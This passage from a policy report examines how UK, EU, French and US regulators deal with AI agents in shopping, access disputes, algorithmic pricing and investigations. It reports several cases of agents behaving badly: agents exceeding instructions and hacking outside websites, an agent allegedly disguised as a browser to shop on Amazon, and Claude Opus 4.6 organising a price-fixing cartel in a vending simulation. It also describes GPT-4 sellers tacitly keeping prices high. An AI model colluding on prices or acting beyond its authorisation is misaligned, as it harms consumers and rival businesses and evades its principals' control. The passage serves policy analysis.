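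This is sound advice, but following it takes up some of the time the agent was meant to save. It also protects people better against some losses than others. If Gareth approves "washing machine, £430, delivery Friday", he has agreed to the price and the date but not to the commission, which the message didn't mention. The CMA also warns that people who delegate for a long time may become worse at spotting errors. Gareth's permission may not be enough for the shop, either. The National Law Review describes a US ruling that a user's consent did not authorise an agent to enter a password-protected account without the site's agreement.

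### Who pays for a mistaken purchase?

Contract law tends to hold people to what their software does. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered automated trades in which a program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court upheld the trades because it found no reason to undo them in what the programmer knew and intended when writing the software. The parties were businesses, and the program followed fixed rules, unlike a language model. Still, a shop that receives a normal order from Gareth's agent has a good argument that it made a normal sale.

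His practical options in the UK depend on what went wrong.

| Mistake | Where Gareth can turn | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The agent orders two machines | The shop, by cancelling within 14 days of delivery | He may have to pay for the return |
| It books a non-refundable hotel for the wrong week | The agent's provider | The 14-day right excludes accommodation for specific dates |
| It pays a fake shop by credit card | The card company, for items over £100 | The claim can fail if the provider took the payment and passed it on |
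| It chooses a dearer shop | The agent's provider | He has to discover the loss and prove it |

The 14-day right to cancel works well because it doesn't depend on who made the mistake, so Gareth can return the second machine without giving a reason. The right is least useful for travel and event bookings, which may be the errands people most want to delegate.

Banks must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise. But if Gareth gave the agent his card details and a £450 limit, his bank will probably say that he authorised any purchase within that limit. US debit card rules are stricter in one respect, because they generally don't treat a payment as unauthorised if the customer gave the card or login to the person who made it, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer allowed to make payments. Regulators wrote this rule with relatives and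 employees in mind, and it isn't settled whether it covers software.

Gareth's remaining option is to pursue the provider. A company that sells a service to British consumers must perform it with reasonable care and skill, and can't remove that duty in its terms. Gareth could argue that reasonable care included making the software check the hotel dates. He would have to make the argument himself, perhaps in a small claim over £200, against a company that holds all the records. The CMA's research paper lists "liability if agent acts outside customer instructions" among the safeguards for a shopping agent, but doesn't specify who should be liable or to what extent. It also doesn't cover liability when the customer's instructions were vague, which is harder still to settle.

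### What authorities outside the UK have done

The FTC's closest completed case concerns a seller's promises. The FTC (2025) sued Air AI in August 2025, alleging that it had advertised "conversational AI" that could replace human customer service staff and, with other services, make business owners large sums. In a March 2026 settlement, the FTC banned the company and its operators from marketing business opportunities and obtained an $18 million judgment, of which they must pay $50,000 because they couldn't afford the rest. The case would have been much the same if the product had not used AI, and the FTC did not have to decide whether the company was responsible for anything the software told a caller.

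The FTC also had specific rules on telemarketing and business opportunities to rely on. It usually can't impose a fine for a first breach of the general ban on deceptive or unfair practices, so it has less leverage than the CMA over a company whose agent misleads people in a new way.

No federal guidance dealt specifically with agents as of July 2026, according to a Congressional Research Service report cited by Forkast. A discussion draft called the AI AGENT Act would set up a registration scheme and make the FTC the main authority for consumer agents, but Congress hasn't passed it. The closest thing to a federal position is what the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said at a Reuters event in September. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, he said that existing law should come first and that companies shouldn't escape liability by talking about agents as if they were people, since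 nobody asks what to do about a tool that did what someone told it to do.

Ferguson also said that audit trails "tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean there is a de facto federal standard under which companies need tamper-proof records of who authorised each task and within what limits, though that is a lot to infer from a remark at a conference.

Five days later the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. The inquiry began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). The Associated Press noted in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) that AI companies had disclosed cases of agents exceeding their instructions and hacking outside websites. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the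 inquiry reportedly covers safety controls and the handling of consumer data, and extends to the evaluation group METR.

This is the first major consumer investigation to focus on what agents did, and it may not fit the FTC's powers well. The FTC can act against an unfair practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. When an agent breaks into another company's servers, the direct victim is a business, so the FTC would have to show how consumers were hurt. Ferguson has insisted on that proof. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because other people's possible misuse of a general tool was not enough. The FTC cancelled the Rytr order in 2025, after he became chair. Consumer law has one advantage over the US hacking statute, which, as the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing, requires a person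 to access a computer intentionally.

State attorneys general have been more willing to sue. PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026) says they rely on long-standing consumer, licensing, privacy and advertising laws. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly deceptive safety claims and over models that could endanger the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Arizona's attorney general has also sued the company, according to *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*. Both suits concern what OpenAI said about safety, so a ruling against the company could do nothing about Gareth's problem.

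In Australia, the ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that it had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept its Copilot AI assistant at a higher price or cancel, without mentioning a cheaper plan that left Copilot out. Here too, the alleged deception came from the company's own messages to customers. The same month, an Australian government review concluded that existing consumer law was mostly adequate for AI products. The Trivago judgment supports that view on hidden steering, since the court penalised the company over its ranking algorithm under existing law.

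The EU has gone furthest towards changing its consumer law. The European Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026 to address practices including manipulative design, unfair personalisation and subscription traps. The act could make agent providers disclose commissions at the time of each purchase, or determine who bears the cost when an agent exceeds its instructions. Parliament and the member states would still have to agree on the text, so it is unlikely to apply before 2028. Under the present rules, national authorities do most of the enforcement, with fines of at least 4% of turnover available in some cross-border cases. Since June 2026, online sellers in the EU have had to provide a simple function for withdrawing from a contract, which an agent could presumably use to undo its own mistake.

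## What can competition authorities do about agents that control access or fix prices?

Competition authorities can order a company with a dominant platform to let rival AI agents use it, as the European Commission did with Meta in June 2026. They can do much less about pricing agents that keep prices high without an agreement between their owners, because high prices break cartel law only when they result from an agreement.

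Suppose the company behind Gareth's shopping agent also owns Shop B, the more expensive shop. A consumer authority would look at whether the company misled Gareth, while a competition authority would be more interested in Shop A, which lost the sale despite its lower price. If agents steer enough shoppers to their owners' shops, shops like A may close, and the remaining shops can then charge more.

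A different problem arises if both shops let AI agents set their prices. Each agent may work out that undercutting the other shop only starts a price war. Gareth then finds the machine at £430 in both shops, and even a shopping agent that acts only in his interest can't save him anything.

### How close are agents to becoming gateways?

Companies may normally favour their own products. Under EU and UK law, this can be an abuse if the company is dominant, meaning it has enough market power to act largely without regard to competitors and customers. The Commission opened a case against Google in 2010 and fined it €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own shopping comparison service above rival ones. The Court of Justice upheld the fine in 2024. Gareth can't see the rival offers, whereas Google's and Trivago's users could.

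France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, opened an inquiry into AI agents on its own initiative in January 2026. It collected about 40 contributions, tested two agents, and published an advisory opinion on 17 July, in which it accused no company of breaking the law. The opinion, *Avis n° 26-A-05 du 17 juillet 2026* (2026), reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the world market for AI agents in May 2026.

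That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Autorité took it from a press article about data from the analytics firm Sensor Tower and doesn't state whether it measures users, visits or something else. The choice of measure affects how the companies compare. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users in March 2026, while Google reported more than 900 million monthly users for its Gemini assistant in May, and a monthly count can include people who opened the app once. A combined share also doesn't make any of the three companies dominant. The same article's headline was that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market for the first time, so the data show a concentrated market in which the leader was losing share.

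The Autorité's findings on barriers are more useful. Launching an agent is fairly easy, because a newcomer can rent a model from a developer or download one with open weights. Renting makes the newcomer dependent on a supplier that may also be a competitor. Growing is much harder, for several reasons:

- **Access to users.** Microsoft puts Copilot into Office, Google puts Gemini into Android, and Meta puts Meta AI into WhatsApp. A company without such products has to find its users one by one.
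- **Data.** Established providers learn from how people use their agents, and some also own a search engine that can find and rank sources. This matters less for specialised agents, such as legal ones, which can work with a client's own documents.
- **Switching.** An agent that remembers a user's habits is more useful than a new one, and users can't easily take that history with them.
- **Running costs.** Agent tasks may use up to 1,000 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes, as ordinary ones. The Autorité cites an estimate that a single response cost 4 US cents in 2023 and that a complex task organised by an agent costs about $1.20 in 2026.

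Some of its evidence suggests otherwise. Many people use several agents at once, which limits lock-in, and OpenAI and Anthropic became leaders without owning an operating system or a messaging app. Agents also account for less than 5% of French online retailers' traffic, so a shop that disappears from an agent's recommendations loses few visitors today. The Autorité reports that this share could approach 25% by 2030, which would make the loss much larger.

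The six recommendations mostly ask authorities to use existing law and companies to behave well.

| | What the Autorité recommends | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apply existing rules fully, try guidelines before legislation, and make any new law at EU level | Governments and regulators |
| 2 | Watch large technology companies' stakes in and partnerships with rival agent developers, users' freedom to replace a default agent, and the criteria agents use to rank services | Competition authorities |
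| 3 | Secure fair access to the channels that distribute agents, including cloud marketplaces for AI models | Competition authorities and the Commission |
| 4 | Help users compare agents, enforce consumer and platform law, analyse agents technically and coordinate better | Public authorities and industry |
| 5 | Let outside agents work with large companies' services, and let users move their data between agents | Companies |
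| 6 | Develop the technical standards for shopping by agent openly, so that no dominant company controls them | Companies and standards bodies |

The last two have no legal force by themselves, but the sixth is still timely because the standards already exist. PPC Land's *France flags lock-in risk* describes two competing standards, one launched by Google with a group of retailers and payment companies, and the other by OpenAI with the payment company Stripe. If one becomes dominant, its owner could influence which shops an agent can buy from. That is some way off. PPC Land also cites a May 2026 scan that found Google's standard on only 26 of more than 3 million websites.

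### The WhatsApp order

The first binding orders in this field have concerned a messaging app owner's control over which agents people can reach. This comes a step before an agent's own control over which shops people can reach.

Companies connect their own systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp for Business interface. Until late 2025, AI companies could use it to offer their assistants to WhatsApp users free of charge. On 15 October 2025, Meta changed its terms to exclude general-purpose assistants other than Meta AI. The ban took full effect on 15 January 2026.

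| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 December 2025 | The Commission opens an investigation |
| 24 December 2025 | Italy's competition authority announces its own temporary order against the ban |
| 9 February 2026 | The Commission tells Meta that it may impose interim measures |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta readmits rival assistants for a fee |
| 15 April 2026 | The Commission objects that the fee amounts to a ban, and adds Italy to its case |
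| 5 May 2026 | The Commission holds a hearing |
| 9 June 2026 | The Commission orders free access |

Interim measures are temporary orders a regulator can impose before it finishes an investigation. The European Commission must show an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. Its *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026) explained that Meta appeared to be dominant in consumer messaging across the European Economic Area, and to have abused that position by refusing access to infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

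That wording has a legal purpose. A dominant company usually has to share what it has built only if rivals can't do without it, which is very hard to prove. But in 2025 the Court of Justice ruled, in a case about Google's Android Auto, that an authority needn't prove this if the company developed the platform for others to use as well. OpenAI can survive without WhatsApp, so the Commission would have had a much harder case under the stricter test.

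The European Commission's order, its first imposing interim measures since 2019, gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 2025. If Meta disobeys, it risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual turnover, plus daily penalties. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the order would last until the investigation ends or until June 2029 at the latest.

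Meta announced an appeal and complained of "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta has a point, because OpenAI is not a struggling start-up, and an order to charge a fair price would have been less intrusive than an order to charge nothing. But Meta had previously chosen to charge nothing, and the Commission would have needed months to set a fair price. The fee is difficult to judge from outside, since Ribera called it economically unsustainable for competitors without giving details. In May, Meta offered one month of free access as a compromise, according to Hancock in *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

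The Commission later published the full decision. According to *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, by the specialist news service MLex, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments in it that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a final decision on whether Meta broke the law, and it has no deadline for one.

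The order came about six months after the Commission opened the case, which was slower than the Italian data protection authority's action against ChatGPT but much faster than the Google Shopping case. Outside Italy, rival assistants still went nearly five months with no access or with access at a price the Commission considered prohibitive, and a small company that relied on WhatsApp might have gone out of business in that time.

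### Amazon and Perplexity

Another dispute over access reached a court before any competition authority took it up. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose agent can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon sued in California in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and continued after being told to stop. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

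The main statute in the case is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US hacking law that prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In 2026 the court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, which is a temporary order made before trial and not a final ruling on who was right. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, see a rule forming under which an agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. If other courts adopt that rule, a shop can exclude any agent it likes.

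Amazon has its own shopping agent and earns money from advertisements that another company's agent may ignore. A competition authority would first ask whether Amazon was dominant, whether it treated outside agents worse than its own, and whether it had a good reason, such as protecting accounts from fraud. A hacking case doesn't address these questions. The WhatsApp reasoning also might not apply, because Amazon opened its shop to customers and sellers but never invited rival agents in. An authority might therefore have to show that those agents couldn't compete without access to the shop.

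Pattison and colleagues propose a strong presumption that people may let an agent that identifies itself use any access they already have. Under their proposal, platforms could restrict agents only to prevent concrete harm, and only by the least restrictive means. This would suit Gareth. A shop that has to serve thousands of automated visits for each sale would like it less, although heavy traffic could count as a concrete harm.

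### How pricing agents can keep prices high

Two shops can keep prices high without an agreement if neither gains by undercutting the other. Say each shop makes a profit of £5,000 a week when they compete and £8,000 when both charge a high price. A shop that cuts its price makes £12,000 a week while the other keeps its price high.

If the other shop's manager checks prices once a week, the shop that cuts its price gains £4,000 before its rival responds. A week of price war then costs it £3,000, so it still ends up £1,000 better off. If the rival's software checks every hour, the gain shrinks to about £24, and the price war still costs £3,000. Faster responses therefore give shops less reason to cut prices. This is awkward for an authority partly because customers would normally welcome a shop that reacts quickly to a competitor's price.

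In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. The programs learned by trial and error to charge high prices and to punish a rival that cut its own, but they needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any real shop could run.

Language models don't need that practice. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer tested them in the same kind of market in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each of two sellers used a copy of GPT-4 to set its price. In every round, the model received its past sales, both sellers' past prices and notes it had written for itself, then chose a new price. The copies couldn't exchange messages, and nobody told them to cooperate. Each was instructed to maximise its own seller's long-run profit. In the basic version of this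 market, a unit costs 1 to make, competition would bring the price to about 1.47, and a single owner of both products would charge about 1.92.

Fish and colleagues ran 21 simulations of 300 rounds for each of two sets of instructions. One set told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other told it that undercutting the competitor usually brings more sales. Prices ended up above the competitive level with both, but pairs of sellers with the first set charged considerably more. A shop owner could easily write either instruction without intending collusion. The models' notes often mentioned avoiding a price war, and further tests indicated that this reasoning contributed to the high prices.

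The second experiment had a clearer result. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run simulated vending machine businesses, let several models compete and email one another. It told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. In February 2026, Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing arrangement that set standard items at $2.50. Many real businesses would ask an agent to maximise profit, though few would tell it to do whatever it took.

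Both experiments used small, artificial markets, and GPT-4 is now an old model. A market with ten sellers, different software and frequent newcomers would be harder to coordinate. Some evidence also comes from real markets, although it concerns older pricing software. Assad, Clark and colleagues studied German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024). Where two or three stations competed locally, profit margins rose only after all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor, which suggests that the software weakened competition rather than just setting prices better.

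### Why the law needs an agreement

EU and UK law prohibit agreements between competitors that restrict competition. They also prohibit "concerted practices", a looser category in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. US law similarly requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. In all three systems, a company may watch its competitors' public prices and adapt to them. The Court of Justice held in its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment that parallel pricing proves coordination only if there is no other plausible explanation.

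That rule was reasonable for human managers, because every sensible business reacts to its rivals' prices and a law against doing so would be hard to obey. With pricing agents, the rule means that the law treats a high price differently depending on how the sellers arrived at it.

| How prices became high | Can an authority treat it as collusion? |
|---|---|
| Sellers agree on prices and use software to keep to them | Yes |
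| Sellers pass confidential plans to each other through one software supplier | Often |
| One seller's agent proposes a price by email and the others' agents accept | Probably |
| Separate agents watch public prices and stop undercutting each other | Probably not |

Britain has a precedent for the first situation. In 2016 the CMA fined the online poster seller Trod £163,371 for agreeing with a competitor that neither would undercut the other on Amazon. People made the agreement, and the two sellers used repricing software to carry it out.

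The vending machine cartel belongs in the third row. The emails would be excellent evidence, and if authorities treat agents like employees, as the CMA does in consumer law, a company could hardly avoid liability by saying that its agent wrote them. The companies could still contest liability because no human at any of them knew about the deal. The ban on agreements is also a concern for AI laboratories that want to coordinate on safety.

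The GPT-4 sellers belong in the last row. They exchanged no messages, used only information that a shop could see on its rival's website, and had been asked by their owners only to make a profit. An investigator could find the aim of avoiding price wars in the models' notes, but a human manager may lawfully have the same aim. The owners are still responsible for the prices, but that does not amount to an agreement between them.

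Authorities could try to treat the sellers as collectively dominant and their prices as abusive. They would then have to work out what the price should have been, and courts have rarely accepted such cases. Banning software from responding to competitors' prices would block price cuts as well as price rises. A narrower rule might require large sellers to test a pricing agent in a simulated market before using it. Fish and colleagues' experiment shows that such a test is feasible, but also that changing the agent's instructions slightly after the test could alter the result.

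### The CMA's hotel investigation

In March 2026 the CMA opened an investigation into whether hotel chains operating in the UK had used a data analytics provider to share competitively sensitive information. The suspected conduct matches the second row of the table, and existing law covers it well. Competitors may not exchange confidential pricing plans, and sending them through a third party doesn't make the exchange legal. The CMA hasn't said that the case involves AI. A lawyer quoted in Pinsent Masons' *CMA examines agentic AI and algorithmic collusion* expects the investigation may reveal whether algorithmic pricing or AI tools played a part.

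The CMA published its latest thinking on algorithmic pricing in the same month. It described the benefits, such as prices that adjust faster to demand, and the risks, and suggested how businesses could reduce those risks. Its research paper on agents and consumers also mentions that agents' behaviour could lead to collusive outcomes. The law firm Pinsent Masons advises companies to put safeguards on their algorithms, data feeds and outside tools. It suggests that training agents to comply with competition law would reduce the risk but not remove it.

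American authorities have gone further on shared software. In 2024, the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any confidential rental data RealPage used to train its software would have to be at least a year old. This addresses the flow of confidential information between landlords, so it would not have affected the two GPT-4 sellers, which had no such information.

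The French authority has so far treated collusion by agents as a future risk. Respondents to its inquiry raised the subject, and Autorité de la concurrence's *AI agents* notes that the risk could become real in online shopping if agents start negotiating prices.

### Which tools fit?

**Sector inquiries** are good for finding problems. The French one took six months and gave other authorities facts they could use, but it binds nobody. Like a sector inquiry, a British market investigation doesn't require a breach of the law, but it can end in binding remedies. That makes it the most promising British tool against pricing agents that never made an agreement. It normally takes up to 18 months, and the CMA would still have to devise a remedy that lowered prices.

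**Interim measures** work best when a company has cut off access it used to allow, because the authority can order the company to restore it. They're harder to use against favouritism inside an agent. If the authority ordered an agent to stop recommending one shop too often, someone would have to decide how often is right.

**The Digital Markets Act (DMA)** sets duties in advance for large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, so the Commission doesn't have to prove dominance or harm in each case. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above similar ones from other companies, which is the rule Gareth would want for his agent. But as of July 2026 the Commission hadn't designated any AI service. It can designate virtual assistants, and in April 2026 it said it would look closely at whether to use that category for AI.

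The thresholds fit a young market poorly. The Commission presumes that a service is an important gateway if it has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three financial years. A very popular agent could therefore go three years without any of these duties. It is also unclear who counts as a business user when an agent buys from shops that never signed up to it. The Commission can still designate a company below the thresholds after a longer investigation.

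The DMA already helps rival agents to reach people through older products. On 16 July 2026 the Commission told Google how it must give competing assistants equal access to Android features, according to the law firm Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point*. Google has until August 2027 to make most of the changes. Meta had five working days, but it only had to restore old terms, while Google has to rebuild parts of an operating system. Although WhatsApp is also a designated service under the DMA, the Commission used ordinary competition law against Meta. Hausfeld suggests it did so because the case was serious and urgent.

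**Merger control** can prevent a gateway from forming if the authority has the power to review the deal. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) gives the example of chip maker Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open AI models, for $12.93 billion. Developers without their own model rely on such platforms, so the deal could affect how easily new agents enter the market. But the EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of turnover in the EU. Hugging Face falls below that threshold, with revenue of about $150 million worldwide.

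National authorities can sometimes refer a smaller deal to the Commission, as Italy did when Nvidia bought the start-up Run:ai. Nvidia challenged the Commission's review in the EU courts, which are due to rule in December 2026. A ruling for Nvidia would make it harder to examine purchases of small but important AI companies. Partnerships can escape review altogether. In 2025 the CMA decided that Microsoft's close partnership with OpenAI didn't qualify for investigation under UK merger rules. This helps explain why the French authority wants such partnerships watched more closely.

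### Could authorities act too early?

Nobody knows yet whether people in five years will reach agents through messaging apps, phones, browsers or something else. If regulators require every messaging app to carry outside assistants, companies may build their businesses around an arrangement that would otherwise have disappeared. The WhatsApp order could also discourage other companies from opening their interfaces, because Meta got into trouble partly for having opened its own. The market is also changing, with Gemini's monthly users more than doubling in the year to May 2026 while ChatGPT's share fell.

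Ribera replies that waiting also does harm. She thinks authorities acted so slowly in some earlier technology markets that dominant companies became too entrenched for anyone to challenge. The Google Shopping case supports her view. By the time the Commission fined Google, seven years into the case, many comparison sites had lost traffic they never recovered. If a company closes while waiting for a decision, the authority can't undo that, whereas it can withdraw a temporary order.

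The objection is stronger against some measures than others. The WhatsApp order restored terms that Meta had chosen itself, and it expires by June 2029, so it does little to lock in a particular market structure. Detailed rules on how an agent must rank shops would be much harder to undo, because shops and developers would design their systems around them. The French authority seems to accept this distinction, since it wants guidelines before legislation. Shopping services that let an agent complete the purchase weren't yet available in France when it published its opinion. Ribera has said that the Commission will use interim measures again if similar circumstances arise.

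## Do these regulators have the skills and powers to examine an agent?

Regulators can usually make a company hand over its AI agent's records, and simple tests of an agent cost little. But regulators have few people who can work out from the results why the agent behaved as it did. The strongest powers to inspect a model cover only some companies, and several firms may each hold part of the evidence about a single task.

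Suppose the CMA wants to know why Gareth's shopping agent paid Shop B £430 for a washing machine that Shop A sold for £400. The receipt doesn't show why. The agent may have favoured Shop B because it paid a higher commission, failed to load Shop A's page or misread a delivery date. Secretly favouring the higher commission could breach consumer law, but a page failing to load might be nobody's fault.

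### What does an examination take?

| What the CMA needs | Who usually has it | Legal route |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of the agent's actions | The agent's provider, with parts at the model developer and the shops | Demands for information |
| Repeated test runs | Nobody, until someone carries them out | Test purchases, or an order to the company to run a test |
| The model and its instructions | The developer has the model and the provider has the instructions | Demands for information, audits and, for some systems, the AI Act |
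| Staff who can read the results | Mostly AI companies and specialist testing groups | None, so the CMA has to hire or borrow them |

Regulators most urgently need an agent's logs, because companies delete them. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority demand any information it needs from a controller or processor and inspect their premises and equipment. The CMA can demand documents and information in consumer and competition cases. The FTC can issue civil investigative demands, which compel a company to produce documents, answer written questions or testify. None of these powers can recover a deleted log. The CMA can order a company to keep information it would otherwise discard, but only under its digital markets powers.

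The AI Act will require companies that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That duty won't apply before December 2027, and a shopping agent would rarely count as high-risk.

Gareth's provider may have a record that the agent compared two shops, the model developer has the exact text that went into the model, and only Shop A knows that its page failed to load. Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem" because no participant has a complete view. The AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to investigate a serious incident, but they point out that it doesn't specifically require the provider to report the result.

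An authority can send each company a separate demand, but this works badly across borders. The EDPB's *Report on the use of SPE external experts in 2025* (2026) summarises research by Helena Kastlova, who drew on answers from 18 data protection authorities inside and outside the EU. She found legal barriers to sharing confidential information and to using investigative powers on behalf of a foreign authority. She also found no mechanism for enforcing the authorities' decisions in countries outside Europe, where many AI companies keep their staff and records.

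The number of test runs matters because an agent may act differently each time. If Gareth's agent picks the more expensive shop in 5% of purchases, someone who tries it once will probably see nothing wrong. They would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Showing that commission is the cause takes more runs. Suppose the agent picks Shop B half the time when both shops pay the same commission, and 60% of the time when Shop B pays more. A tester would need about 390 runs of each situation to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance.

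At the $1.20 per complex task that the French competition authority cites, those 780 runs would cost under $1,000, excluding staff time. Changing the commission is harder, because a customer can't do it. UK consumer law lets the CMA make test purchases, but the CMA would need the provider's help to run a controlled comparison. Its digital markets powers let it order a company to carry out a specified test, but those powers exist mainly for companies with strategic market status, so a smaller provider might never receive such an order. The provider may also have replaced the model since Gareth's purchase, in which case the CMA would be testing a different agent.

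The provider's standing instructions are ordinary text, so an investigator can check them for a line about commission. The model itself is a very large set of numbers, and an official who obtained a copy would learn little without the computers to run it and the skill to design tests.

The AI Act gives authorities the most explicit powers to examine an agent. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they can demand full access to documentation and datasets and, under certain conditions, to source code. They can also inspect premises unannounced and obtain samples of a product to reverse-engineer. But some of these powers apply only to high-risk systems, and it isn't always clear which systems those are. In a study of 106 uses of AI that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of them.

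The AI Office has similar powers over developers of the most capable models, but it has no clear source of computing power for testing them. Renting it from a commercial cloud company could create security risks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has priority access to national supercomputers.

### France's test of ChatGPT and Gemini

The best public example of a regulator testing agents comes from France, where the Autorité de la concurrence put the same 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini between 20 and 30 May 2026. It queried the two companies' systems through their APIs, the interfaces that other software uses, with web search switched on. PPC Land incorrectly reported that the authority had built its own agents for the test.

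Staff first asked a generative AI model to write realistic questions from would-be buyers, in different styles and with details such as dates and budgets. They then checked the questions by hand.

| Subject | First questions | Follow-up questions |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics | 100 | 100 |
| Household appliances | 100 | 100 |
| Transport | 100 | None |
| Hotels and other accommodation | 50 | None |

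The Autorité would first ask for a product, such as a laptop that is comfortable for long typing sessions, and then, in the same conversation, ask for offers with prices from French retailers. It recorded which websites each system consulted and which ones ChatGPT cited. Gemini's answers had no citations, so the Autorité could only list the sites Gemini had consulted.

ChatGPT and Gemini relied on different sources. ChatGPT used the discussion forum Reddit for 87% of the first questions, while Gemini's most frequent source was YouTube, at 19%. For follow-up questions, Gemini used the price comparison site Idealo 87% of the time. ChatGPT almost always ran four searches and often translated the French question into English, which brought in more English-language sites. Gemini averaged 2.8 searches for a first question and more than six for a follow-up. For the 50 hotel questions, the Autorité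 counted 276 domains for Gemini and 152 for ChatGPT.

ChatGPT consulted Reddit 306 times for the first questions but cited it only twice. A shopper who checks the links in the answer can't tell how much Reddit contributed, and neither could a consumer authority that relied on citations to show where an agent's advice came from.

The published results contain a mistake. The Autorité reports that ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 49% of the follow-ups, but it appears to have divided 171 consultations by the 350 first questions. Dividing by the 200 follow-ups, as it did for Gemini, gives 85.5%. That is almost the same as for the first questions, whereas the 49% figure suggests that ChatGPT used Reddit much less once a shopper asked for prices. The mistake is easy to spot because the Autorité published the counts. It also released its data and code and invited others to correct the method.

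The Autorité warns that the results have no statistical significance and that the companies' apps may behave differently from their APIs. It also expects the method to become outdated quickly, because future shopping agents may get product catalogues through direct connections instead of searching the web. It reports no repeated runs of the same question, so the results don't show how much answers vary between attempts. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain differences as large as those over Reddit and Idealo.

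A more serious limit is that the experiment tracked websites and didn't assess the quality of the advice. Neither system bought anything, and the Autorité didn't measure whether they recommended the cheapest offer or favoured a commercial partner. The test would not have revealed Gareth's £30 loss. But it does show that a regulator can gather useful facts about an agent in eleven days of testing, through interfaces open to any paying customer.

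### How many people do the authorities have?

Ireland's DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025 and €29.12 million in funding for the year, about €1 million more than in 2024. Its new cases, which include requests for advice as well as complaints, rose by 45%, from 11,091 in 2024 to 16,160 in 2025. Funding per new case therefore fell from roughly €2,500 to €1,800. The DPC concluded 11,734 cases in 2025.

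AI added to this workload. The Data Protection Commission reports that many people used it to write their complaints, which made the documents longer and more complex. An official has to read ten pages of legal argument even if someone used AI to produce them in a few minutes.

Complaints have risen more steeply at the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions. It received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555 in 2024, and linked the increase to AI tools, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints*. Most are inadmissible, but staff have to look at each one before rejecting it.

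Britain's ICO has far more money than Ireland's DPC. The ICO's *Financial Report* (2026) puts its spending at £106.4 million in the year to March 2026, up from £91.8 million, with £79.6 million going on staff. Organisations that handle personal data paid £98 million in fees, and the ICO kept £4.4 million from fines. The Irish state funds the DPC, which keeps none of its fines.

The main consumer and competition authorities in Britain and the United States have been shrinking. The FTC's chair told Congress in 2025 that the agency had begun the financial year with about 1,315 staff and was heading for about 1,100. The CMA planned in 2025 to cut about a tenth of its staff. Many of the EU's data protection authorities are much smaller. When the browser company Brave surveyed them in 2020, half had annual budgets below €5 million and only a handful had more than ten technical specialists. That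 survey predates the spread of generative AI, and some authorities have grown since.

A regulator's total headcount is a poor guide to its technical skill. The EU's AI Office reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, against a goal of 140, but they included lawyers, economists and policy analysts. Only two of its six units work on enforcing the rules on agents. The independent experts who led drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone. Germany's draft law provided for 100 posts at its national AI Act authority.

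Gardhouse and colleagues compare the AI Office with METR, which has 30 staff and works almost entirely on the risks of agents built on the most advanced models. The comparison is fair for the AI Office, which oversees those models, but a consumer authority has an easier job when it only needs to check whether a refund agent misstates customers' rights.

Pay makes specialists hard to recruit. Gardhouse and colleagues collected these figures for base salaries:

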